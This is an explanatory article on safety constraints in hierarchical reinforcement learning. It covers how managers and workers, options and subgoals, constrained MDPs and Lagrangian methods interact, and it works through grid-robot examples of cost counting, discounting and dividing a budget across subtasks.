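# Safety constraints on managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

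## What are managers, workers and safety constraints in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between levels. In the common two-level design, a high-level policy called the manager sets a goal every so often, and a low-level policy called the worker picks an action at every time step to pursue it. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety constraints, which are limits on harm, so that a delivery robot, for example, arrives without hitting anyone. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) reported very few studies that combined hierarchy with safety constraints. Unlike with a single policy, designers of such a system must choose whether to constrain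 the manager, the worker or both.

### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on anything earlier.

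A policy assigns each state a probability for every available action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by learning a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given state or state-action pair.

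For example, a robot on a grid starts at (0,0), moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and has to reach (6,0). A wet patch covers the cells where x is 2 or 3 and y runs from −1 to 1, and each step in the patch has a cost of 1. The manager gives the worker a target position, called a subgoal, every 10 steps. The straight route to (6,0) takes 6 steps, two of them in the patch. The dry route takes 10 steps, going up to y = 2, past the patch and back down.

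### Managers that choose options

In one kind of hierarchy, the manager chooses from a menu of multi-step behaviours. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) named these behaviours options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Each option has a set of states where it may start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops once the door is open. When an option ends, the manager chooses again. The time step at which it chooses is a decision point, and the state in which one option ends and the next begins is the handover state. Ordinary actions are options that last exactly one step. A skill is an option that was trained beforehand and is offered to the manager unchanged.

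A manager that chooses among options no longer faces an MDP, since its choices last for different numbers of steps. It faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which each choice leads to a next state after a variable delay. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options becomes an SMDP when the agent runs every option to its end. The best achievable value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ is then

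$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o') \right]$$

where $k$, the number of steps the option takes, can vary from one run to the next. The factor $\gamma^k$ charges the manager for the time that its choice used up. Costs can go through an equation of the same form, though discounting and variable duration complicate the count.

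Options can make planning faster. In one demonstration, Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms where each move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. They supplied eight options, two per room, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. When the goal was a doorway, planning with these options produced accurate values for every cell after two passes, whereas planning with single moves produced them only for cells within two cells of the goal.

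That speed comes from ignoring what goes on inside an option. Standard SMDP learning treats each option as an "indivisible, opaque unit". The learner records where the option started, where it ended, how long it took and the total reward. An option that carries the robot from (1,0) to (4,0) starts dry and ends dry, so its endpoints don't show the wet cells between them. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that a manager need not follow an option to its end. At every step, it can compare the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and interrupt the option when a new choice looks better. This gives the manager more decision points but requires it to evaluate its choice at each step.

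### Managers that set subgoals

In the other kind of hierarchy, the manager sets a target instead of choosing from a menu. This approach goes back to feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) summarises its central idea as each level telling the level below what to achieve but not how. Dayan and Hinton also wanted to hide the environment's reward entirely from the lower levels. The worker instead receives an intrinsic reward for following the manager's choice.

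Vezhnevets and colleagues built a neural-network version with modules called Manager and Worker. The Manager outputs a direction in a learned representation of the state, with a horizon of 10 steps, and the Worker earns intrinsic reward when the state moves in that direction. They relaxed the feudal rule of hiding the task reward from workers by training the Worker on a weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward.

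Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learned representation. In their method, HIRO, the manager picks a desired change in the observed state, $g_t$, at fixed intervals, and the worker's intrinsic reward is minus the distance still to go:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

After each step, a fixed formula adjusts $g_t$ so that the target stays in the same place. If the manager sets a change of (6,0) as the goal for a robot at (0,0) and the robot moves one cell right, the remaining change is (5,0) and the worker's reward for that step is −5. The manager receives the task reward over the whole interval.

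HIRO did well on tasks that policies without a hierarchy failed. With HIRO, a simulated four-legged robot reached the far end of a U-shaped corridor in about 99% of trials, while a single-policy variant made almost no progress on the test tasks. But because both levels train at once, the worker keeps changing, so a subgoal that produced one path early in training may produce another later, and the manager's old experience becomes misleading. Nachum and colleagues dealt with this by relabelling past subgoals with ones that better explain the worker's actions. The same drift would affect any record of how much harm a subgoal led to.

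Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept this arrangement and gave the worker no direct access to the task reward. They restricted the manager to subgoals that the agent can reach within $k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of steps between the manager's decisions. They proved that this restriction still allows an optimal policy in a deterministic environment where every state can lead to every other. Their method, HRAC, limits subgoals to make learning more efficient and does not consider harm. *S3* (2026) still uses a manager that learns from task reward and sets a subgoal at fixed intervals, with a worker rewarded for getting close to it.

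Suppose the manager sets the target (6,0) on the grid, and the worker's intrinsic reward at each step is minus its remaining distance to the target. On the straight route through the water, the distances after each step are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the undiscounted total is −15. The best dry route earns about −31 because the worker spends longer away from the target. A worker that has learned this reward well will therefore walk through the water every time.

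### Costs, budgets and the Lagrangian method

One way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. HIRO's developers tested it on such a task, where a simulated robot gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb it touches. The average score was about 3, which could mean three apples and no bombs or ten apples and seven bombs.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, a number that measures harm or rule-breaking. The designer sets a cost budget $d$, and the problem becomes

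$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected total cost under policy $\pi$. No amount of extra reward excuses a policy that overspends.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The price, written λ, is the Lagrange multiplier, and the learner maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

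while it adjusts the multiplier by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls, never below zero, while it underspends. The appeal is practical. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal equals the value of the reward plus the multiplier times the value of the cost. With the sign of the multiplier reversed, so that cost counts as a penalty, an ordinary algorithm can therefore train on "reward minus λ times cost" as if it were a single reward.

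Suppose the robot loses 1 point of reward per step, so the straight route earns −6 and the dry route −10. Suppose also that the budget is 1 and η is 0.5. At λ = 0 the robot takes the straight route, which has a cost of 2 and exceeds the budget by 1, so λ rises to 0.5. The robot keeps taking the straight route until λ reaches 2, where both routes score −10 before the constant term. λ then moves up and down around 2 as the robot switches between the routes. Half the trips have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of 0, so the average cost is 1, which meets the budget. The robot exceeded the budget on every trip before λ reached 2, so a Lagrangian learner does not prevent violations early in training.

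Hierarchical methods apply the same rule one level at a time. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) gives the manager a cost critic, a learned estimate of the cost from a given state and subgoal to the end of the episode. The manager's training objective includes this estimate multiplied by λ, and λ rises by the amount the estimate exceeds the budget. The paper also lists unstable multiplier updates among the known weaknesses of constrained optimisation.

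### Three kinds of constraint

The robot that alternates between routes satisfies its budget, yet half of its trips go through the water. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer meant by a constraint. Wachi and colleagues collect seven formulations from the literature, and three of them matter most for hierarchies:

- A limit on expected total cost, as in the CMDP above: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d$. The alternating robot meets it with $d = 1$.
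- A limit on the probability of any violation during the episode: $\Pr[\text{some } s_h \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$. The alternating robot violates in half its trips, so it fails for any δ below 0.5.
- A rule for every step, or state-wise constraint: $c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi$ at every step $h$, with probability 1. With ξ = 0 this means that the robot never enters the patch, and only the dry route passes.

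The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on cost can also limit that probability. When each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.05 guarantees a violation probability of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues report that researchers use this inequality as a conservative substitute for the probability limit, which is hard to optimise directly. A limit on probability does not guarantee the same limit on expected cost. A robot that enters the patch on one trip in twenty but gets stuck there for 100 steps has a violation probability of 5% and an expected cost of 5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a well-chosen cost, the cost limit can imply the probability limit, but the two formulations are still different problems.

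*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most CMDP methods optimise cumulative cost. The convenience of the Lagrangian method largely explains this. Even where a total is the right quantity to constrain, limiting its average over episodes may not be enough. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate cumulative constraints with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that meets the limit only on average will sometimes run out before it gets there. The battery needs a budget that holds on every trip, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate and stricter formulation. Speed limits suit a state-wise constraint whose threshold changes along the road.

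### Where the constraint can sit

The two levels differ in what they observe and what they control.

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | every $k$ steps, or when an option ends | at every step |
| Observes | the state at its decision point, then the reward and cost summed over the interval | the state at every step and the current subgoal or option |
| Controls | where the worker heads next | the actions, and so the route |
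| Lacks | control of the steps between decisions | control of later subgoals and, unless the designer supplies it, knowledge of the budget left |

A constraint on the manager alone limits which subgoals or options it may choose, or assigns them a cost. The check can be a cost critic, a shield (a component that blocks or replaces choices it judges unsafe) or a reachability test of what could happen after the choice. Such a manager can plan around a hazard many steps ahead and track the total cost over an episode. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (Pereira and Engel, 2015) describes a hand-written version, in which a human expert fixes which behaviours run and in what order, and confines learning to designated parts of that plan.

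A constraint on the worker alone applies directly to the actions that cause harm. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* describes an earlier method that adds a safety layer to HIRO. For each action, the layer solves a small optimisation problem and substitutes a safe action. The manager still chooses subgoals for task reward. The worker in such a system can respond to a wet cell immediately in front of it, but it cannot change the subgoal.

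Gorbov and colleagues constrain both levels. Their manager uses a weighted cost estimate and also learns to prefer subgoals that a model classifies as safe. Their worker learns from short rollouts simulated in a model of the environment. Constraining both levels takes more work, since each needs its own safety signal, and the two signals can conflict.

The value of each placement depends on whether the worker's actions respect the manager's constraint, and whether the worker can satisfy its own constraint while reaching the manager's subgoals. If the manager may set only dry subgoals, it can still choose (6,0), and the distance reward sends the worker through the patch at a cost of 2. The cell (7,0) passes HRAC's test of being reachable within 10 steps because it is 7 steps away through the patch, but the dry route takes 11. A worker banned from wet cells therefore runs out of time one cell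 short. If the worker is only penalized for cost, it may cross the patch anyway because the intrinsic reward for arriving outweighs the penalty.

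## How is the cost of a multi-step decision counted?

When the worker crosses the wet patch on its way to (6,0), it incurs a cost partway through carrying out a single manager decision. A cost budget covers every step of the episode, so the manager needs a rule for converting the costs of individual steps into a cost for each of its decisions. A small mistake in that rule can make an unsafe manager appear to meet its budget.

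### The constrained SMDP

Adding a cost and a budget to an SMDP gives a constrained SMDP. It consists of a set of states, the options that may start in each state, a reward and a cost for every step, a discount factor γ, a budget $d$, and the joint probability $p(s', k \mid s, o)$ that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, describe it as a CMDP whose transitions also have a duration. If the manager makes its decisions at time steps $t_0, t_1, t_2, \ldots$, its problem is

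$$\max_\mu J_r(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e} \gamma^{t_e} C_e\right] \le d$$

where μ is the manager's policy and $C_e$ is the discounted cost inside the option chosen at decision $e$. The exponent of γ is the time step $t_e$, so a long option pushes everything after it further into the future.

A constrained SMDP can also have a state-wise constraint instead of a budget. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of robots that must not collide. Each robot's manager sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, but the collision rule applies at every step.

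A robot often does not know its exact state. In the partially observable version of the constrained SMDP, the robot receives noisy observations while an option runs, and the manager works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The cost of an action is its average cost over those states, weighted by their probabilities. If the belief gives a 0.7 probability that the next cell is wet, entering it has a cost of 0.7. Jamgochian and colleagues extend an earlier proof about rewards to show that treating beliefs as states leaves the expected reward and expected cost of every policy unchanged, so the same cost equation works for the fully and partially observable versions.

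### The manager's cost equation

Suppose option $o$ starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and ends after $k$ steps, and let $c_{t+1}$ be the cost of the step taken at time $t$. The discounted cost from $t$ onwards splits at the handover state:

$$c_{t+1} + \gamma c_{t+2} + \cdots = \left(c_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} c_{t+k}\right) + \gamma^{k}\left(c_{t+k+1} + \gamma c_{t+k+2} + \cdots\right)$$

The terms before the split are the cost inside the option. The terms after it, without the factor $\gamma^k$, are what the manager would count if it started afresh in the handover state. Taking expectations gives

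$$Q_c(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{i} c_{t+1+i} + \gamma^{k}\, V_c(s_{t+k}) \right]$$

where $V_c(s')$ is the average of $Q_c(s',o')$ over the options that the manager would choose in $s'$.

For example, take an option that moves the robot ten steps to the right, from (0,0) to (10,0), with γ = 0.99. Its second and third steps enter wet cells, so the cost inside the option is 0.99 + 0.9801 = 1.97. If the manager's estimate of the cost from (10,0) onwards is 0.5, that adds 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5 = 0.45, and the cost value of the option is 2.42.

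The reward equation has the same form, because the split only requires the total to be a discounted sum, whether of rewards or costs. Pereira and Engel's learning rule for option rewards moves the old estimate towards the reward inside the option plus $\gamma^k$ times the value at the handover state. A cost critic can use the same rule with costs. Jamgochian and colleagues' planner, COBeTS, simulates an option step by step, sums discounted reward and cost in parallel, and then adds $\gamma^k$ times the estimates for the handover state.

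The two equations differ in their last term. The equation for the best achievable reward takes the maximum over the next option. A cost critic should average over the options the manager will choose, since the manager picks them for reward as well as for low cost. Replacing the average with a minimum gives the lowest cost that any manager could achieve with the same options. If that minimum exceeds the budget, no manager can meet the budget with those options.

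Without discounting, a later option's cost is weighted by the probability of running that option. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (Hong and Williams, 2022) gives the example of a robot leaving a burning building where each door is locked with probability 0.1. If a locked door forces a detour with a fire damage of 3, the detour adds 0.3 to the plan's expected damage. An option's cost also depends on where it starts, so Hong and Williams require each activity to begin with the distribution of states in which the previous one ends.

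### The recursion for a state-wise constraint

A budget adds costs up, so a dry stretch can compensate for a wet one. Under a state-wise constraint, $c \le \xi$ must hold at every step, and the manager needs to know the largest cost on any single step:

$$W(s,o) = \max_{\text{outcomes}} \; \max\bigl(c_{t+1}, \ldots, c_{t+k},\; W(s_{t+k})\bigr)$$

Here $W(s')$ is the largest $W(s',o')$ among the options that the manager might choose in $s'$, and the outer maximum covers every way the option could unfold with non-zero probability. The choice obeys the rule exactly when $W(s,o) \le \xi$. $W$ is a reachability value, the worst violation from a state onwards. It has no discount factor, so a violation 500 steps away counts as much as one on the next step.

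Suppose cost is the water's depth, which is 0.2 in the first wet column and 0.8 in the second. The discounted sum for the straight run is 0.98 and the maximum is 0.8. A second identical patch further along would raise the sum but not the maximum.

An ordinary cost critic averages over outcomes, which gives wrong answers when cost is measured by the worst step. Suppose the worst step inside an option has a cost of 0.5, and the option is equally likely to end in a state whose worst future cost is 1 or one whose worst future cost is 0. A critic that averages the future costs and then takes the maximum gives 0.5, but in half of the runs the worst cost is 1. A limit on the probability of any violation needs a different recursion, which multiplies the chance of completing the current option safely by the chance of staying safe afterwards.

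Designers can also build the rule into the option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) calls these constrained options. Its agent searches for mathematical objects with an unusually large diameter. One of its options may pass only through states whose diameter stays above a threshold. This rule guides the search rather than preventing harm, but it has the same structure as a ban on wet cells.

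A constraint can also fall between a limit on the total cost and a rule for every step. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected discounted cost still to come, and applies that limit after every history the agent could reach. In a hierarchy, this includes points in the middle of an option, when the manager is not making a decision. Suppose an option takes 99 dry steps and then crosses the patch on steps 100 and 101. At the start, the discounted cost to come is 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74, which satisfies a limit of 1. Just before the water it is 1.99, which exceeds the limit, but a manager that checks only when it chooses an option would still approve this one.

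### Reading cost only at decision points

The simplest mistake is to count only the cost of the states at decision points. The ten-step run to the right starts at (0,0) and ends at (10,0), which are both dry, so the manager records a cost of 0 when the true cost is 1.97. Because the manager never records any cost, its Lagrange multiplier stays at zero, and more training does not help.

To fix this, the worker's loop can add up the costs at every step and pass the sum to the manager. Guo and colleagues keep separate indices for time steps and decisions, which makes the two harder to confuse.

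A milder version of the error adds up the costs inside the option without discounting them. Gorbov and colleagues define the manager's reward this way, as a plain sum over each interval, and train the cost critic on the cumulative cost in the same way. For the straight run, this gives 2 instead of 1.97, which hardly matters. For an option with a cost of 1 on each of 100 steps, it gives 100 instead of 63.

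### Discounting per decision instead of per step

A programmer who reuses a standard algorithm for the manager may apply its discount factor of 0.99 once per decision. After ten 10-step options, the next cost then has a weight of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, but counted in time steps it should be 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. Guo and colleagues avoid this by discounting by $\gamma^{\tau}$ at each decision, where τ is the number of steps between decisions. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, the discount is 0.90 per decision.

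When every decision lasts the same number of steps, discounting per decision amounts to using a different discount factor per step. For example, a factor of 0.99 per 10-step decision is about 0.999 per step. Gorbov and colleagues, whose manager decides at fixed intervals, discount the manager's reward per decision, which is consistent as long as everything else in the problem uses the same factor.

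When options differ in length, no single discount factor per step is equivalent to discounting per decision, and the manager can change the recorded cost of harm by dividing the journey differently. Suppose the water is 100 steps away. If the manager gets there with ten 10-step options, the cost of entering has a weight of 0.90. If it uses a hundred single steps, the weight is 0.37. The robot enters the water at the same time and suffers the same harm in both cases, but using single steps cuts the recorded cost by more than half.

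Problems also arise when the reward critic discounts per step and the cost critic discounts per decision, because the Lagrangian method's combined signal requires a shared discount factor. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a result for constrained problems in which the objective and the constraints each have their own discount factor. If any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy makes a fixed choice for each state after a certain step. Before that step, the policy may depend on the time and randomise between actions. A manager that observes only the current state, and not the elapsed time, cannot follow such a policy.

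### Comparing a discounted estimate with an undiscounted budget

Designers usually state a budget as an undiscounted total, such as 25 wet steps per episode, whereas a critic usually estimates a discounted total. A policy with an average cost of 0.05 per step over 500 steps has an undiscounted total of 25, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the total is about 5. If the budget is 10, the critic's estimate is half the budget, although the policy's actual total is two and a half times the budget.

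The size of the gap depends on when the costs occur:

| When the cost occurs in a 500-step episode | Plain total | Discounted total (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step for the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| 0.05 per step throughout | 25 | 5.0 |
| 1 per step for the last 25 steps | 25 | 0.2 |

Training a manager on the discounted cost encourages it to postpone harm, because costs late in the episode count for very little. Reducing the budget from 10 to about 2 to account for discounting is correct only if the costs stay evenly spread over the episode.

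Gorbov and colleagues define the budget as the largest allowed sum of costs over an episode, but they require the manager's discounted cost estimate to stay below it. Discounting once per decision, rather than once per step, brings the estimate closer to the undiscounted total but still leaves a gap. With decisions every 10 steps and a factor of 0.99 per decision, a steady cost of 0.05 per step would produce an estimate of about 20 against a true total of 25, so a budget of 22 would appear to be met when it had been exceeded. In their experiments, the method met its budget consistently across random seeds. That may be partly due to the separate safety terms in the training of both levels, so the result does not show that comparing a discounted estimate with an undiscounted budget is sound.

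A designer can make the units match in two straightforward ways. Jamgochian and colleagues define the budget as a discounted total from the start, which is consistent but is no longer a count of harmful steps. The other way is to keep the plain total and update the Lagrange multiplier from the total cost measured in recent episodes. The critic then only has to rank the manager's choices, although a discounted critic will still give late harm almost no weight.

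For some systems that run indefinitely, designers limit the average cost instead of the total. When decisions vary in length, this average can be defined in more than one way. *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) compares the expected cost per unit of time with the ratio of expected total cost to expected total duration over a number of decisions. It proves that optimal policies exist under both definitions, but they can differ when the manager randomises once at the start between fixed policies.

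Suppose a manager flips a coin once at the start. On heads, it always uses a 1-step option with a cost of 1. On tails, it always uses a 9-step option with no cost. The expected cost per unit of time is 0.5, because half of all runs have a cost of 1 at every step. Over $n$ decisions, the expected total cost is $0.5n$ and the expected total duration is $5n$, so the ratio of expected cost to expected duration is 0.1. A limit of 0.2 would permit this manager if it applied to the ratio, but forbid it if it applied to the expected cost per unit of time.

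### Training the manager on costs from an earlier worker

The cost equation assumes that an option started in a given state always leads to the same distribution of costs. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that learning at the level of options inherits the usual convergence guarantees because the state where an option starts is enough to predict what follows. This assumption holds for a fixed set of options but not while the worker is still learning, and many algorithms train on stored experience from thousands of episodes ago, when the worker may have behaved differently.

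Suppose an untrained worker, told to go to (6,0), wanders near the start and never reaches the water, so its cost is 0. Later the worker learns to go straight there, at a cost of 1.97. If 80% of the stored records come from the untrained worker, the average recorded cost is 0.39, and a manager with a budget of 1 would keep choosing (6,0). If instead the worker used to cross the water and has since learned the dry route, the same mixture gives an average of 1.58, and the manager loses reward by avoiding a subgoal that has become safe.

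Relabelling old subgoals, as Nachum and colleagues did for rewards, can help. If the stored record also contains the cost of the worker's actions, relabelling corrects both the cost and the reward. Relabelling fails when no subgoal would lead the current worker to take those actions, which is likely for the clumsy early behaviour in this example.

Another remedy is to stop the worker from changing. Guo and colleagues use a worker with fixed control equations, so the manager learns from the same process throughout training. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bottom-up training schedule in which a level begins its final stage of training only after the levels below it have finished learning. They designed it for reward, but a manager trained this way would also learn from up-to-date costs if it discarded the records from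 before the worker stopped changing.

### What a menu of options rules out

Even when costs are counted correctly, a manager that chooses among options is limited by the options it has. Suppose the robot at (0,0) has two options for reaching (6,0). One goes straight through the patch at a cost of 2, and the other crosses the corner at (2,1) at a cost of 1. With a budget of 0.5, no policy over these options is feasible, although a robot choosing single moves could take the dry route at a cost of 0.

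A Lagrangian learner in this position settles on the corner route and keeps raising the penalty λ on cost. With a step size of 0.5, λ grows by 0.25 at every update, without limit. From this growth alone, the designer can't tell whether the learner needs more time or none of the available policies is safe. The version of the cost equation with a minimum shows that none is safe, because the lowest achievable cost is 1, which exceeds the budget.

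Adding every single-step move to the set of options, which Jamgochian and colleagues allow, restores the lost policies but also much of the search that the options were meant to avoid. With four choices at each decision and predictable outcomes, planning 20 steps ahead means considering 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of single moves, compared with 16 sequences of 10-step options.

Designers can also train options to fit the manager's plan. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) learns each option by solving a CMDP whose constraints govern where the option takes the agent and whose objective is the option's reward. Designers could add a constraint on harm, though the paper's constraints are meant to make the manager's simplified model accurate.

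Restricting the available policies can lower the achievable reward even when a feasible policy remains. Hong and Williams note that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise, but they consider only deterministic policies because these are easier to explain and rely on in applications such as aircraft operations. The robot that alternates between the straight and dry routes meets a budget of 1 and earns −8 on average. A deterministic manager with the same two routes must always take the dry one to meet that budget, and earns −10.

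Committing to an option causes a separate loss. Suppose that in one trip out of ten the first wet cell jams the robot's wheels, and each jammed step has a cost of 1. A manager committed to a 10-step option keeps pushing from step 2 to step 10, for a cost of 9. A manager that can choose again at every step backs out after a cost of 1 and goes round. Since a normal crossing has a cost of 2, the expected cost is 2.7 with commitment and 1.9 without it. With a budget of 2, only the manager that can interrupt its option meets the limit.

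Committing to an action does no harm when the state does not change between decisions. *Continuous time discounted jump Markov decision processes* studies systems whose state stays constant until it jumps. In these systems, anything achieved by changing actions between jumps can also be achieved by randomising at the jumps, even under constraints. An option differs because the state changes at every step while it runs.

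Liu and Jing measured how much reward a manager loses by committing to its choices. In a small grid where each step has a reward of −1, a manager trained to commit scored −12. Letting the same manager choose again at every step raised the score to −11, and retraining it to choose at every step raised it to −8. They also tested a four-room maze with eight options, where a third of moves slipped at random. The average number of steps to the goal fell from 28.9 to 23.4 when a trained manager could choose again at every step, and to 16.8 when its training also aimed at choosing at every step. Managers that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse, apparently because long, committed behaviours help an agent explore.

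These experiments did not include costs, and the improvement does not guarantee that a policy stays within a budget. Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, a manager that is optimal under commitment does at least as well when it chooses again at every step. For a Lagrangian learner, this result applies to the combined score, reward minus λ times cost. If λ is 2 and choosing again adds 3 to the reward and 1 to the cost, the combined score rises by 1, but a policy that was exactly at its budget now exceeds it. A designer who allows interruption after training therefore has to measure the cost again.

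Interruption also helps only while a safe alternative exists. Jamgochian and colleagues suggest monitoring a running option and replanning when a violation approaches, but they warn that the robot may already be in a state with no safe plan.

Still, a planner may be unable to find the best policy over single actions. In one of Jamgochian and colleagues' tests, a robot on a line is unsure of its position and must reach a goal. Moving towards a light improves its position estimate, but going too far past the light takes it into a forbidden zone. COBeTS, choosing among hand-written options, earned an average reward of 68.6, while two planners that searched over single actions earned 5.9 and −9.2. All three stayed within the cost budget on average. When all the options were safe from the starting position, COBeTS met the budget even with very little search, whereas the single-action planner in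 that comparison needed many more search steps to do so. These results depend on experts having written suitable options in advance, which Jamgochian and colleagues name as a significant limitation of the method.

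## Can a manager keep to a cost budget for the whole task?

A manager that counts its costs correctly still has to decide how much of the budget to give each subtask. Hierarchy is useful largely because designers can solve subtasks separately. For example, a worker can learn to reach a door without knowing what comes after it. A cost budget for the whole episode makes the subtasks less independent, because the best way to reach the door now depends on how much of the budget the later subtasks need.

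Suppose a task has two subtasks, each with a careful and a risky way of doing it, and a total budget of 10.

| | Careful way | Risky way |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask A | reward 4, cost 2 | reward 10, cost 8 |
| Subtask B | reward 5, cost 2 | reward 6, cost 8 |

A designer who plans each subtask alone with the full budget of 10 picks the risky way for both, which gives a reward of 16 but also a cost of 16. An even split gives each subtask 5, which is only enough for the careful ways, so the reward is 9 and 6 units of the budget go unused. The best split gives 8 to A and 2 to B, for a reward of 15. The designer can't find this split by looking at A alone, because it also depends on how little B gains from a larger share.

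A penalty on cost can restore some of the independence. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost, the risky way of doing A scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the careful way 4 − 1 = 3. For B, the risky way scores 2 and the careful way 4. Picking the higher score for each subtask separately therefore gives the right choices, and any penalty between 1/6 and 1 gives the same result. HRAC-LAG, a version of HRAC whose manager has a Lagrange multiplier, learns such a penalty during training.

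A penalty per unit of cost doesn't always work. With a budget of 9, every penalty below 1 leads to a total cost of at least 10, and every penalty above 1 leads to a cost of 4 and a reward of 9. A manager that may randomise can use the plan with cost 10 and reward 15 on five trips out of six and the plan with cost 4 on the rest, for an average cost of 9 and an average reward of 14. A deterministic manager that keeps to the budget can get a reward of at most 9.

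### A fresh allowance at every call

The most direct way to build a constrained hierarchy is to train a worker on a CMDP with a cost budget of 10 and let the manager call it repeatedly. Each training episode is a single call, so the worker learns to incur a cost of up to 10 per call. If the manager calls it 20 times, the total cost can reach 200 even though the worker never violates its own constraint. In the two-subtask example, giving each subtask its own budget of 10 leads to the total of 16.

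Discounting makes the overrun look smaller but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99 and calls of 10 steps, a limit of $d$ per call allows a discounted total of $d(1 + 0.90 + 0.82 + \cdots)$, which approaches $10.5d$ in a long episode.

Dividing the budget by the number of calls keeps the total within budget, but it still gives every call the same allowance, and the manager may not know in advance how many calls it will make. The manager can instead choose a different allowance for each call. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, name two requirements. The manager must keep the sum of the allowances within the total budget, and the worker must be able to maximise reward under whatever allowance it gets. They judged that existing constrained reinforcement learning could meet neither requirement.

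### Dividing the budget by branch and bound

If the designer has an accurate model of the environment, a planner can search for the best division directly. Hong and Williams did this in 2022 with branch and bound, a method that splits a space of possibilities into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best answer. Each point in their space is one way of dividing the budget among the subtasks. Their planner minimises time, but the same steps work for reward. In the two-subtask example, the space is a square with A's share on one side and B's on the other, both from 0 to 10:

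1. Give each subtask the largest share found anywhere in the square. Both take the risky way, so no division can earn more than 16. This plan costs 16, so it isn't valid.
2. Cut the square in half along A's share. If A gets at most 5, the reward can't exceed 4 + 6 = 10. If A gets more, the limit is still 16.
3. Cut the more promising half along B's share. If B gets at most 5, the plan earns 10 + 5 = 15 at a cost of 10, which is valid.
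4. One region could still beat 15, the one that gives both subtasks at least 5. Cut it along A's share. If A gets less than 7.5, the reward can't exceed 10. If A gets more, the two shares add up to at least 12.5, which is over the budget. No region can beat 15, so the search ends.

In a real problem, each subtask is a constrained planning problem over many states. The planner solves the subtasks in the order the robot carries them out.

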